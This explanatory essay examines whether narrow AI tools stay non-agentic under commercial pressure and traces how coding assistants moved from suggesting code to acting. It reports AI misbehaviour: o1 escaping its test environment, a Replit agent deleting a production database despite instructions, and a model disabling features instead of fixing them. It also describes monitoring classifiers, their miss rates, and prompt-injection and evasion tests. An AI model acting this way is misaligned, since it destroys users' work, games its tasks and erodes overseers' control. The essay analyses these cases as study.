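# Whether narrow superhuman AI systems can stay non-agentic under commercial and competitive pressure

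## What makes a system narrow, superhuman or agentic

AlphaFold is a program from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and much of what it does in a cell depends on that shape. A biologist enters the amino acid sequence as a string of letters, and the program returns three-dimensional coordinates for the atoms, with confidence scores that estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is. The program then stops. It doesn't order chemicals or plan experiments, and the biologist decides what to do with the predicted structure.

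Several AI systems beat every human expert at one task and only give answers. Their developers work in a market that is moving toward general assistants that write software, browse the web and call other programs to get a job done. This raises the questions of whether the narrow systems can stay narrow in that market and whether people can stay in charge of what happens to the systems' answers. Narrowness concerns how many kinds of work a system can do, superhuman performance concerns how well it does that work, and agency concerns whether it acts. A system can change in one of these respects without changing in the others.

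### Breadth and skill

A narrow system is competent in one domain and unable to do useful work outside it. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, including some it was never specifically trained for. The training method alone doesn't show whether a system is narrow or general. Some people call language models narrow because they learn largely by predicting the next word. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, thinks this is misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the training produces a general system.

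Aguirre also points out that narrowness matters because it makes a system predictable in one important respect. We know that a top chess program will only play chess, even though nobody can predict its moves (anyone who could would be able to beat it). The range of things a general-purpose model may do is itself uncertain. For example, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-4 to produce accurate text, and it developed abilities its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

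Superhuman means better than the best human experts at a stated task, by a stated measure. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises a scheme, proposed by Morris and colleagues, that grades systems by the share of people they outperform: more than 50% for "competent", 90% for "expert", 99% for "virtuoso" and everyone for "superhuman". Google DeepMind's AlphaGo is superhuman at the board game Go and not competent at anything else. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints the full grid, which classifies systems by both skill and breadth and lists AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI.

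Whether a system counts as superhuman depends on the stated task. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts a protein's structure from its sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists can. But scientists who need to be sure of a structure measure it in a laboratory, and AlphaFold is not superhuman at that. The same paper notes that computers have outdone people at arithmetic for decades, so the label is not alarming in itself.

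### What makes something an agent

A system is agentic to the degree that it pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions. The field has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) complain in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and its own use of other programs. A fixed script that handles refunds from start to finish would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Lassiter and Bent prefer to grade systems on five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time.

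For questions of control a shorter list is more useful. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, name three ingredients of agency, each of which comes in degrees:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and still have none.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal.
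- Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to pose a serious risk of escaping human control, so removing any one would eliminate most of that risk. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and they don't rely on it entirely. Their proposed question-answering design, Scientist AI, eliminates goals and also minimizes affordances as a second safeguard in case the first fails.

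The table places four kinds of system on these scales.

| System | Breadth | Skill | Goal | Actions open to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Superhuman | Winning | Legal moves on a board |
| AlphaFold | One prediction task | Superhuman | None | None beyond returning its answer |
| Chatbot that only answers | Many subjects | Varies by task | Comes from its tuning and the user's request | Text for a person to read |
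| Coding agent | Many subjects, chiefly software | Varies by task | The job the user sets | Editing files, running programs |

AlphaFold's row needs some defence, since training did push the program toward something. Bengio and colleagues use a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, to show when training gives a system a goal. The classifier has no goal if it learns only to match its probabilities to the data, but it has a preference if its designers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. AlphaFold resembles the classifier without a preference, because its training rewarded closeness to structures that laboratories had measured and didn't favour any fold for its own sake.

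Chatbots are harder to classify. On the same account, a language model that has only learned the patterns of human text has no goal, but developers usually then tune it to follow instructions and earn good ratings from people, which gives it one. Its affordances are small but not zero, because its text can influence the person who reads it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) includes this kind of influence in a scale of efficacy from 0 to 5. A system that can only observe scores 0. One with a limited set of actions scores 2 if it affects the world only through people and 3 if it acts on physical things directly.

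### Displaying the answer or carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell gave an early and clear account of what it would take for a powerful AI to remain a tool, meaning a system that returns information and leaves every action to a person or another program. While assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity that worried about AI destroying humanity, he argued with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, in a call and emails, over a short sketch of such a program (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The program predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data, scores each outcome by what the user asked for and selects the action with the best score. Its last line reports that action to the user.

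A year later, Karnofsky reduced this to two steps in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Tools and agents both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then displays A, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent executes A. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

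If step one is a separate part of the program, a programmer can leave out the instruction to act and keep all of the intelligence. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software was built this way. Watson, IBM's quiz-show program, could list its top candidate answers with their scores without speaking any of them aloud. Karnofsky also counted the chess engine Rybka as a tool, which is compatible with Bengio's view that a chess-playing AI has a goal. An engine ranks a win above a loss whether it shows its best move to a student or plays the move in an online game, but it is an agent in Karnofsky's sense only when it plays the move.

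But separability also means that another programmer can add back whatever the first one left out. Tallinn immediately objected that someone need only attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks the tool for the best next action and carries it out. His example was a loop that asks the tool which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which he said was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. Asked again whether adding such a loop would be trivial, he conceded, "Probably though not definitely."

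The part about temptation has not held up. The driverless-car company Waymo sells rides in vehicles that plan a route and then drive it. Tallinn had also foreseen that groups with competing systems would want to minimise the time those systems spend waiting for a human. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, goes further and argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as more valuable. Even Karnofsky suggested that developers could let a tool skip human review of particular data-gathering steps once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. That is sensible, but it still removes a point at which a human has to approve what the system does.

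A deeper objection is that modern AI may not have separate steps for calculating and for pursuing results. Karnofsky pictured a program whose lines a person had written and could delete. But developers train neural networks instead of writing them line by line, and the habits that make a network effective may come with a tendency to push toward results. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that engineers cannot make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, and that more effective training tends to produce more agent-like behaviour. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The example is a warning about what training does to a model, but it is weaker evidence about tools than it seems, because o1 could do this only where its testers had let it run commands. Training may well blur the line between calculating and pursuing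 within the model, but somebody still has to connect the model's output to something that acts.

### Where three properties overlap

Aguirre uses a diagram of three overlapping circles to represent autonomy (independence of action), generality (the breadth of tasks a system can take on) and intelligence (its competence at them), and locates the danger where all three overlap. A system high on all three could replace people wholesale and would be very hard to control, and Aguirre wants governments to stop anyone from building it.

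*Engineering the future*, a later chapter in the web edition of *Keep The Future Human*, adds examples at the edges of the diagram. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. AlphaGo is extremely capable, but narrow and easy to control. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and need serious effort to manage. Tools can still be dangerous, and Aguirre likens them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

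Aguirre treats breadth as a separate property and combines goals and actions under autonomy, whereas Bengio and colleagues treat narrow training as one way of limiting intelligence. Aguirre's division suits AlphaFold better, since the program excels at its task but has no breadth. A driverless car is a good test of both divisions because it acts by itself and may drive very well, but can do nothing else. Bengio and colleagues think people might operate narrow agents like this safely if the limits on their abilities keep the risk of losing control small enough, though they warn that several narrow systems could collude.

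The diagram encourages people to place each program separately, which is a weakness because parts that each sit safely in one circle can add up to a system that sits in the middle. Keep The Future Human presents this as an opportunity for engineers to combine modest components into a system that is general and highly capable as a whole but still under strict human control. That may be possible, but the control would have to come from how the parts fit together, because inspecting any single part would reveal nothing wrong.

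### Model, system and deployment

It therefore matters whether "narrow" or "agentic" describes the model, the system or the deployment. The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights. The system is the model plus the software around it. That software is a scaffold if it gives the model memory, a loop of repeated steps and the ability to call other programs. An orchestrator is a scaffold that assigns parts of a task to several models, or to several roles of one model, and combines the results. The deployment is how people use the system, especially who approves what.

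A change in the scaffold can turn a tool into an agent even if the model's weights stay the same. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could do this to the non-agentic design they propose, by writing a program that repeatedly asks the model what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note more generally that one model can have very different agentic profiles depending on its environment and the tools its developers attach. The chatbot and the coding agent in the table, for example, could run on the same weights.

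Deployment also varies independently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial system that can only recommend trades with one that executes them, and a medical system that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices. The underlying analysis could be the same in each pair. Their scale of autonomy runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight. At A.2, the person must stay engaged and be ready to take over at any time. This is a weaker requirement than having a human in the loop, where a person must approve each action before the system carries it out. Marketing tends to obscure this difference, and users may be unsure which arrangement they have. Shome and colleagues, cited by Lassiter and Bent, found that some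 people misunderstood when an agent needed them to step in.

Capability containment is any technical, design or legal measure that limits what a system can do, as opposed to what people ask it to do. For example, a company can contain a coding agent by not giving it the password to the company's database, rather than just telling it not to touch the database.

### Four ways to lose the limits

A developer could permanently freeze AlphaFold's weights without closing any of the routes below, by which a narrow system stops being narrow or people stop controlling the consequences of its answers.

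1. Someone removes the approval step. Suppose a laboratory has a chemist look over each predicted structure before a robot starts work on it. The predictions prove reliable, the chemist becomes the slowest part of the process, and the laboratory wires the output straight to the robot. Only the deployment has changed.

2. A general agent calls the narrow model. An orchestrator running on a language model picks a protein, sends the sequence to AlphaFold, reads the coordinates and chooses the next experiment. AlphaFold is as much a tool as it ever was, since a tool may leave the action to another program, but the whole system now has a superhuman skill and a goal to use it for.

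3. A general model replaces the narrow one. If a general-purpose model predicts structures well enough by itself, customers may stop paying for a separate program. The narrow system never changes at all. People stop using it, and its limits go with it.

4. The seller widens the product's purpose. Regulated products have an intended use, the purpose for which a regulator approves them. In medicine, a company that wants to market a product for a further purpose generally needs new approval, although doctors may often use an approved product in other ways on their own judgement. A company whose software detects one condition on one kind of scan can apply to add a second condition, then a third, then a draft of the whole report. Each application may be reasonable on its own, and the product at the end of the series may no longer be narrow in any useful sense.

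## Why agents tend to outperform and outsell tools

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since expanded) gives two reasons for taking these four routes that would apply in almost any market. The first is that agents are worth more to their owners because they do the job instead of advising on it. The second is that the freedom to choose actions makes a system better at prediction, which was supposed to be the tool's speciality. If Gwern is right, a company that sells only tools will lose customers because its products are less convenient, and later because they are less accurate.

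### Waiting for the human

The economic argument starts from the premise that customers want the whole job done, and accept advice when no product will do it for them. Someone who asks for driving directions wants to arrive, and would often rather not drive at all. Even an excellent stock tip is useless to an investor if it expires in a few microseconds.

Speed adds to this. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a human reviewer takes up a fraction f of the total time and everything else becomes s times faster, then

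speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

If human review takes a fraction f of the time a task originally needs, speeding up the rest can never make the whole task more than 1/f times faster. A reviewer who takes half the time therefore limits the speed-up to a factor of two, which Gwern calls a crippling disadvantage for a high-speed trading firm.

Human review also slows the process by a larger factor as the AI improves. Suppose a program needs five minutes to draft an insurance decision and a clerk needs five minutes to check it. Removing the clerk's check would double the speed. If a new version of the program drafts the decision in 30 seconds, the whole process takes five and a half minutes, and the check accounts for 91% of that time. Removing the check would then make the process 11 times as fast.

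This matters most when a late decision is worthless. An insurer with a backlog can clear ten times as many cases by employing ten clerks instead of one, even though each case still takes five and a half minutes. For the insurer, the limit described by Amdahl's law mainly adds to wages, and it has to decide whether the checking is worth paying for.

In his 2012 *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute disputed Holden Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software works as a tool. Yudkowsky argued that most software acts without asking anyone. A computer moves data around its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without showing the user a list of options. He thought we overestimate how often programs consult us because we only notice the ones that do. Programmers leave the human out whenever getting human advice takes too much time or effort or adds too little,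 which in Yudkowsky's view is most of the time.

A human who works with a tool can make its results worse. Gwern points to computer-assisted chess, where human partners at first chose the moves but later lost games through stray mouse clicks. People lose skills they stop practising, and they check a tool's answers less carefully the more they trust it. The raters who graded answers for OpenAI's language models were easily fooled by text that was fluent but wrong, or outside their knowledge.

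AI companies have responded to this demand. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. When Meta released its own coding agent in August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) saw it as more evidence that a current model's most important trait is how well it sustains long sequences of calls to other programs.

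### How choosing improves predicting

The second half of Gwern's argument is that the ability to act helps even a system that only answers questions. Some data are much more informative than others, and a system that can choose its data learns faster.

A system that chooses which data to collect can learn from far fewer examples. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether a sample survived at one temperature. A system given results at random temperatures needs on the order of 1,000 tests to locate the failure point to within a degree. If it picks the temperatures itself, it needs about ten, because it can test the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat. More generally, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε can fall from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Gwern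 cites this result, which comes from a toy problem in research on active learning, where the learner selects its own examples. Gwern also cites gains of 50% or more over simple designs for adaptive experiments, which shift their effort toward whatever is still uncertain.

Gwern finds choices like this at every level of machine learning. While computing an answer, a network can give more weight to some parts of the input (a technique called attention) or spend longer on the hard parts. During training, a program can pick the next batch of examples. Another program can search for a better network design, and a system connected to the outside world can run experiments.

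A fixed dataset can leave out situations that a program needs to learn to handle. AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict the moves in a collection of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Go players avoid certain hopeless sequences so reliably that records of their games barely contain them, and programs trained only on those records can respond to them very badly. A program that generates its own games encounters these positions and learns how to play them.

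YouTube made a similar change in a commercial product. Its recommender used to work by predicting what a viewer would watch next. YouTube then adopted REINFORCE, a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. The new system took account of how a recommendation would affect later viewing, and the work's lead author called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Viewers still choose what to click, so they still use the recommender as a tool, but its training gave it a goal concerning what they do. Gwern suspects that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, has become something similar, since Google presumably keeps adjusting it to increase use and drivers who follow its routes change the traffic it predicts.

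These examples support a weaker conclusion than the essay draws. Gwern lists attention as a kind of action, and AlphaFold's network relies on it, yet AlphaFold still returns its coordinates and stops. An engineer could also use an agent to select a predictor's training data, then sell only the predictor, with its weights frozen. People who build tools can therefore get most of the benefits of choosing. But a tool cannot learn by itself from the effects of its actions in the world. A person could run the experiments it suggests and feed back the results, but the system would then have to wait for that person, which again limits its overall speed under Amdahl's law.

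Gwern acknowledges that systems making all these choices are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, and that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Language models acquired most of their breadth by predicting a fixed body of text, which counts against the idea that a system has to act to become intelligent. It is weaker evidence that tools will stay tools, because people with goals wrote the text, and Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early OpenAI model trained only on prediction, could imitate agents. The researcher Eric Drexler, whose 2019 report appears in Gwern's reading list, accepts that agency has benefits but still expects narrow tools to win economically.

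### Is a tool just an agent that holds back?

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves as a tool. Let T be the set of all behaviours open to a tool and A the set of all behaviours open to an agent. Since A contains everything in T, the best behaviour in A must be at least as good as the best in T:

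max V over A ≥ max V over T

Here V is the value of the results. The agent does better than the tool when acting helps and matches it otherwise.

The mathematics is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while customers choose between systems that somebody has managed to train. Gwern states two of the conditions for an agent to do better in practice. It needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it has to look far enough ahead to benefit from exploring.

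Agents don't always meet the first condition. In October 2026, Willison relayed a complaint from game developers who had asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review and found that it had switched off the insecure features instead of fixing them. Huyen (2025) also points out that an agent's accuracy falls as a task takes more steps. A model that is right 95% of the time at each step will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and never repaired, so they underestimate the success rate of an agent that tests its own work. But when a tool returns a single answer, a person has a chance to catch a mistake before anything builds on it.

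The proof also assumes that V already includes the costs and risks of acting. In practice, companies bear these separately and care about them a great deal. Cohen, Kajiyama and Cohen (2026) note that research on automated design produces sophisticated agents with better results, whereas studies of deployed agents find that their builders focus much more on simplicity, controllability and predictable running costs. These builders still choose agents over tools, but their priorities suggest that they will give up some performance in return for limits. Kapoor and Narayanan, two critics of the view that AI will soon escape human control, co-wrote a paper that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because, as the Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarises it, reliability has lagged behind.

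The proof does not account for the value of a guarantee. An agent that has learned to leave a patient's drug pump alone may behave exactly like a program with no connection to the pump. But the hospital can check the wiring to confirm that the program has no connection, while it has to trust that the agent learned to leave the pump alone. The more harm a wrong action could do, the more a hospital should pay for a program that can't take it.

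### A planner that recommends itself

Stuart Armstrong's short post *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning markets. Suppose someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal using its controller's resources, such as money, energy and social influence. The tool is itself one of those resources, and possibly the most capable one, so for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. The conversion could be a side effect of something complicated, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

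One commenter thought that telling the tool to do a finite task and then stop would prevent this. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. A better objection to Armstrong's argument is that the tool could find this plan only if it had a model of itself, could predict what it would do once released and could compare that future with others. A system with those abilities already plans like an agent. His argument therefore doesn't explain how a system without them would acquire them, and it doesn't apply to AlphaFold, which has no model of itself and doesn't search through plans.

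It does apply to a general-purpose model that people ask for strategies. Yudkowsky makes the related point that a system which only proposes plans would look much like an agent on the inside, since both need a model of the world and a way to search for actions. Safety then depends entirely on the person who reads the plan. In Yudkowsky's example, a system offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but its users can't even verify that the protein will fold as promised. AlphaFold has since made that check easier, but a reviewer who uses it is relying on a second AI to judge the first.

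People would let a machine act even if it never suggested that they do so. Another commenter under Armstrong's post asked how anyone would keep humans from making a tool more of an agent when each small addition seems like a good idea at the time. A company faces this question whenever it considers dropping an approval step.

### When dropping the reviewer pays

Suppose a company's AI makes a stream of decisions and a person checks each one. Let h be the cost of a review, p the AI's error rate, q the share of errors that the reviewer catches and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. On average a review prevents a loss of p × q × L, so the company saves money by removing the reviewer when

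h > p × q × L

As a hypothetical example, suppose a review costs $5, the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches half of its errors. The reviewer then catches one error in every 200 decisions, and 200 reviews cost $1,000. If an uncaught error costs $500, the company is spending $1,000 to avoid losing $500 and should drop the review. If an uncaught error costs $50,000, the review is well worth paying for. The company breaks even when an uncaught error costs $1,000.

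| Situation | Error rate | Share caught | Loss the company bears | Value of one review | Does dropping a $5 review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | 1% | 50% | $500 | $2.50 | Yes |
| Large losses | 1% | 50% | $50,000 | $250 | No |
| Large losses, far fewer errors | 0.01% | 50% | $50,000 | $2.50 | Yes |
| Large losses, fewer errors, inattentive reviewer | 0.1% | 5% | $50,000 | $2.50 | Yes |
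| Large losses that fall mostly on others | 1% | 50% | $500 of $50,000 | $2.50 | Yes |

Error rates can fall quickly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted in February 2026, said that coding agents basically didn't work before December 2025 and basically had worked since. When the stakes are $50,000, dropping the review saves money once the AI makes fewer than one error in 5,000 decisions. This can be reasonable, because at one error in 10,000, the AI working alone causes an expected loss of $5 per decision, against $250 for the old system with its reviewer. But to be about 95% confident that the error rate is that low, the company would need roughly 30,000 checked decisions without an error, and nobody checks the decisions once the reviewer has gone.

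A reviewer who hasn't seen a mistake for a month is likely to look less closely, so q may fall along with p, and both declines make the review less valuable. Managers can also reduce attention by giving reviewers more work. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that could give a doctor more time with each patient, or could let the practice's managers give that doctor five times the patients and fire the other four doctors. In the second case, a doctor would still be in the loop but would have a fifth of the time for each patient.

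The formula overstates the value of review because it assumes that reviewers never overrule a correct answer. Suppose the reviewer in the example also overrules one correct answer in 200, and each of these mistakes costs as much as an AI error. The harm then almost cancels the benefit. Even when an error costs $50,000, the review is worth only about $2.50, so the company should drop it.

Who pays for the errors matters as much as how many there are. In the last row of the table, the company bears 1% of a $50,000 loss and other people bear the rest. It saves $5 by dropping a review that was worth $250 to everyone combined. A law that made the company pay for the whole loss would reverse the decision without any change to the AI. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so even under such a law it would undervalue protection against a disaster big enough to bankrupt it.

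Companies can also check only some decisions. Suppose the AI can flag the 10% of decisions it is least sure of, and these contain 80% of its errors. The error rate among the flagged decisions is 8%, so with losses of $500, reviewing one is worth $20, well above its $5 cost. The company would catch 80% of the errors that full review catches for a tenth of the money. Most decisions would then go through without approval, but a person would still do useful work.

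### The case for slow and controlled adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that market forces will mostly favour human control of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity, whose full effects on factories took decades because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect businesses to keep people in control mainly because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense."

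They agree with Gwern that, in most settings, requiring a person to approve every action either turns that person into a rubber stamp or makes the system lose out to a less safe competitor. But they see this as only one form of control, and an extreme one. A company can also audit a system before and during use, monitor it and step in when something looks wrong, or install an automatic cut-off. It can restrict the system to the data and programs its task requires, and design its actions so that people can undo them. People may still control an agent well in these ways, even though it is no longer a tool.

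Their evidence for slow adoption begins with about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most rely on statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health-software company Epic sold a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so its predictions depended partly on whether treatment had already begun.

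The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their institutions. This is a good answer to the claim that high-stakes fields adopt AI slowly, but it is much weaker evidence about agents. One of the project's members, a doctor, describes colleagues typing in a treatment plan and asking whether the AI sees any problems, which is using AI as a tool. Chatbots may have spread quickly through medicine partly because they left every action to the doctor.

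Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of safety helping companies compete. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the companies' safety records helped cause these results. But the sample is small, with Tesla as the only other company, and Cruise lost its licence through regulation rather than competition. Waymo also succeeded with cars that drive without a human, so the example is evidence that careful agents can beat careless ones, which is compatible with Gwern's view that agents beat tools.

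Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently. TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and market forces did little to protect users. When a car crashes, people can usually see who is responsible, but researchers still argue about which harms a video feed causes. In the formula, L may be large for society while the company's share of it stays close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can end a race to cut safety by making companies bear these costs, as it did with steamboats and meatpacking. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although some of Gwern's examples of disappearing human control are military.

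Their view has held fairly steady since. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stresses that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still expects the speed of human and organisational change to be the main constraint. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) makes an exception for a sudden break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) denies that the technology itself favours replacing people, and attributes the industry's preference for automation partly to economic incentives and the culture of computer science. Gwern could accept the point about incentives, since the economic half of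 his essay is almost entirely about them.

### What would tell them apart

Where mistakes do little harm, both sides of the debate over whether AI systems can stay non-agentic expect companies to stop having a person approve each action. So a customer-service program that starts issuing small refunds without approval isn't evidence for either side.

Gwern disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about work where mistakes are serious and people can trace them to the company responsible. Gwern expects human approval to become a formality there too and then disappear, though law and the fear of disaster will slow this or perhaps stop it in places. Narayanan and Kapoor expect approval to give way gradually to audits, monitoring and built-in limits, and they expect companies that skip these to lose money, customers or their licence. It would be strong evidence for Gwern's view if human checks in a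 field vanished within a few years, nothing replaced them and the boldest company prospered. Strong evidence against it would be customers in some field still paying for tools long after reliable agents became available.

The claim that agents outperform tools needs a separate test from the claim that they outsell them, because a tool could lose customers while remaining more accurate. If Gwern is right, predictors that learn from a fixed set of data should fall behind systems that choose their own experiments. A frozen model such as AlphaFold would count against this prediction if it stayed the best in its field for years while agents had ample opportunity to overtake it.

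## How software that suggested came to act

Human sign-off on AI actions has declined fastest in programming, and the companies involved have published unusually detailed data about it. In five years, coding products went from completing a programmer's line of code to rewriting large programs overnight without supervision.

### From one line to a whole program

In June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and review code, previewed Copilot, an "AI pair programmer" that suggested whole lines or functions (GitHub, 2021). A programmer could press a key to accept a suggestion, or ignore it and keep typing. Copilot couldn't run the code or decide what to write next.

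The editor extension, rather than the model, limited Copilot to making suggestions. According to GitHub's early product page, the extension sent the programmer's code and comments to a service that used OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on both source code and ordinary language. GitHub could therefore change the software around the model to let Copilot take actions.

These products added chat in 2023, and programmers began pasting in answers as well as accepting completions. In 2025 several companies released agents with a scaffold that let the model open and edit files, run commands and read the results. An agent can run tests on the code it writes, read the error message and try again, while a completion model writes a function once and gets no feedback on whether it works. This makes agents far more useful, but each attempt is an action that somebody has to approve or let through.

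GitHub's own agent, released in May 2025, takes a written task and returns a pull request, which is a bundle of proposed changes for other people to review. GitHub required a person to approve each pull request before any automated building or deployment could start. A year later, GitHub (2026) offered to sell other companies the software that runs its agents. The software was made for programming, but GitHub suggested customer support as one use.

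| Date | What the software does | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Completes a line or a function | Each suggestion |
| 2023 | Answers questions in a chat | Each passage pasted into the program |
| 2025 | Edits files, runs commands and tests | Each action by default, then the finished change |
| August 2026 | Works while an automated check screens its commands (the new default in Claude Code) | Plans, some blocked commands and the finished change |

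Customers of the code editor Cursor moved quickly from line completion to agents. Michael Truell, who runs the company, wrote in February 2026 that line completion had 2.5 users for every agent user in March 2025. Less than a year later, agent users outnumbered completion users two to one. Cursor has also reported that the median pull request more than doubled in size after the first week of January, so reviewers have more to read in each finished change.

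*The system around the code* (Siddiqi, 2026) describes the best-known accident, which happened in July 2025. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had spent nine days building software with an agent from the company Replit when it deleted his production database, despite repeated instructions in capital letters. Replit responded by separating the development environment from the live one, so that an agent working in the first couldn't reach the second. Siddiqi considers this separation basic engineering practice and objects to calling the incident an AI problem. But programmers had neglected it for decades with less risk, because their tools couldn't issue a delete command by themselves.

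### Who dropped the approval step

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings, and many users did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time they reached 750.

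The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving steps and start watching for trouble. This is plausible, though people don't always interrupt to exercise oversight. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

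The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. They grew steadily, without jumping when new models came out, so people were probably giving more freedom to models they already had.

By the summer, users had got into the habit of approving permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that they approved 97% of them; the newsletter Resilient Cyber had earlier put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed the checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

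A high approval rate could mean that most commands are harmless. To test this, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not why. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once testers had seen 50 prompts.

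Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, sends each action to a classifier that blocks those it judges destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. Human reviewers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

The testers weren't protecting their own work, and a programmer with a live customer database might read commands more carefully. Anthropic also gains when its agents run for longer, since customers get more done and buy more. It reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. But neither point easily explains an effect this large. An agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode let through more of them than the testers did.

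Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In an evaluation Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 such attacks on Anthropic's newest models in auto mode failed. When the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with actions designed to get past it, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

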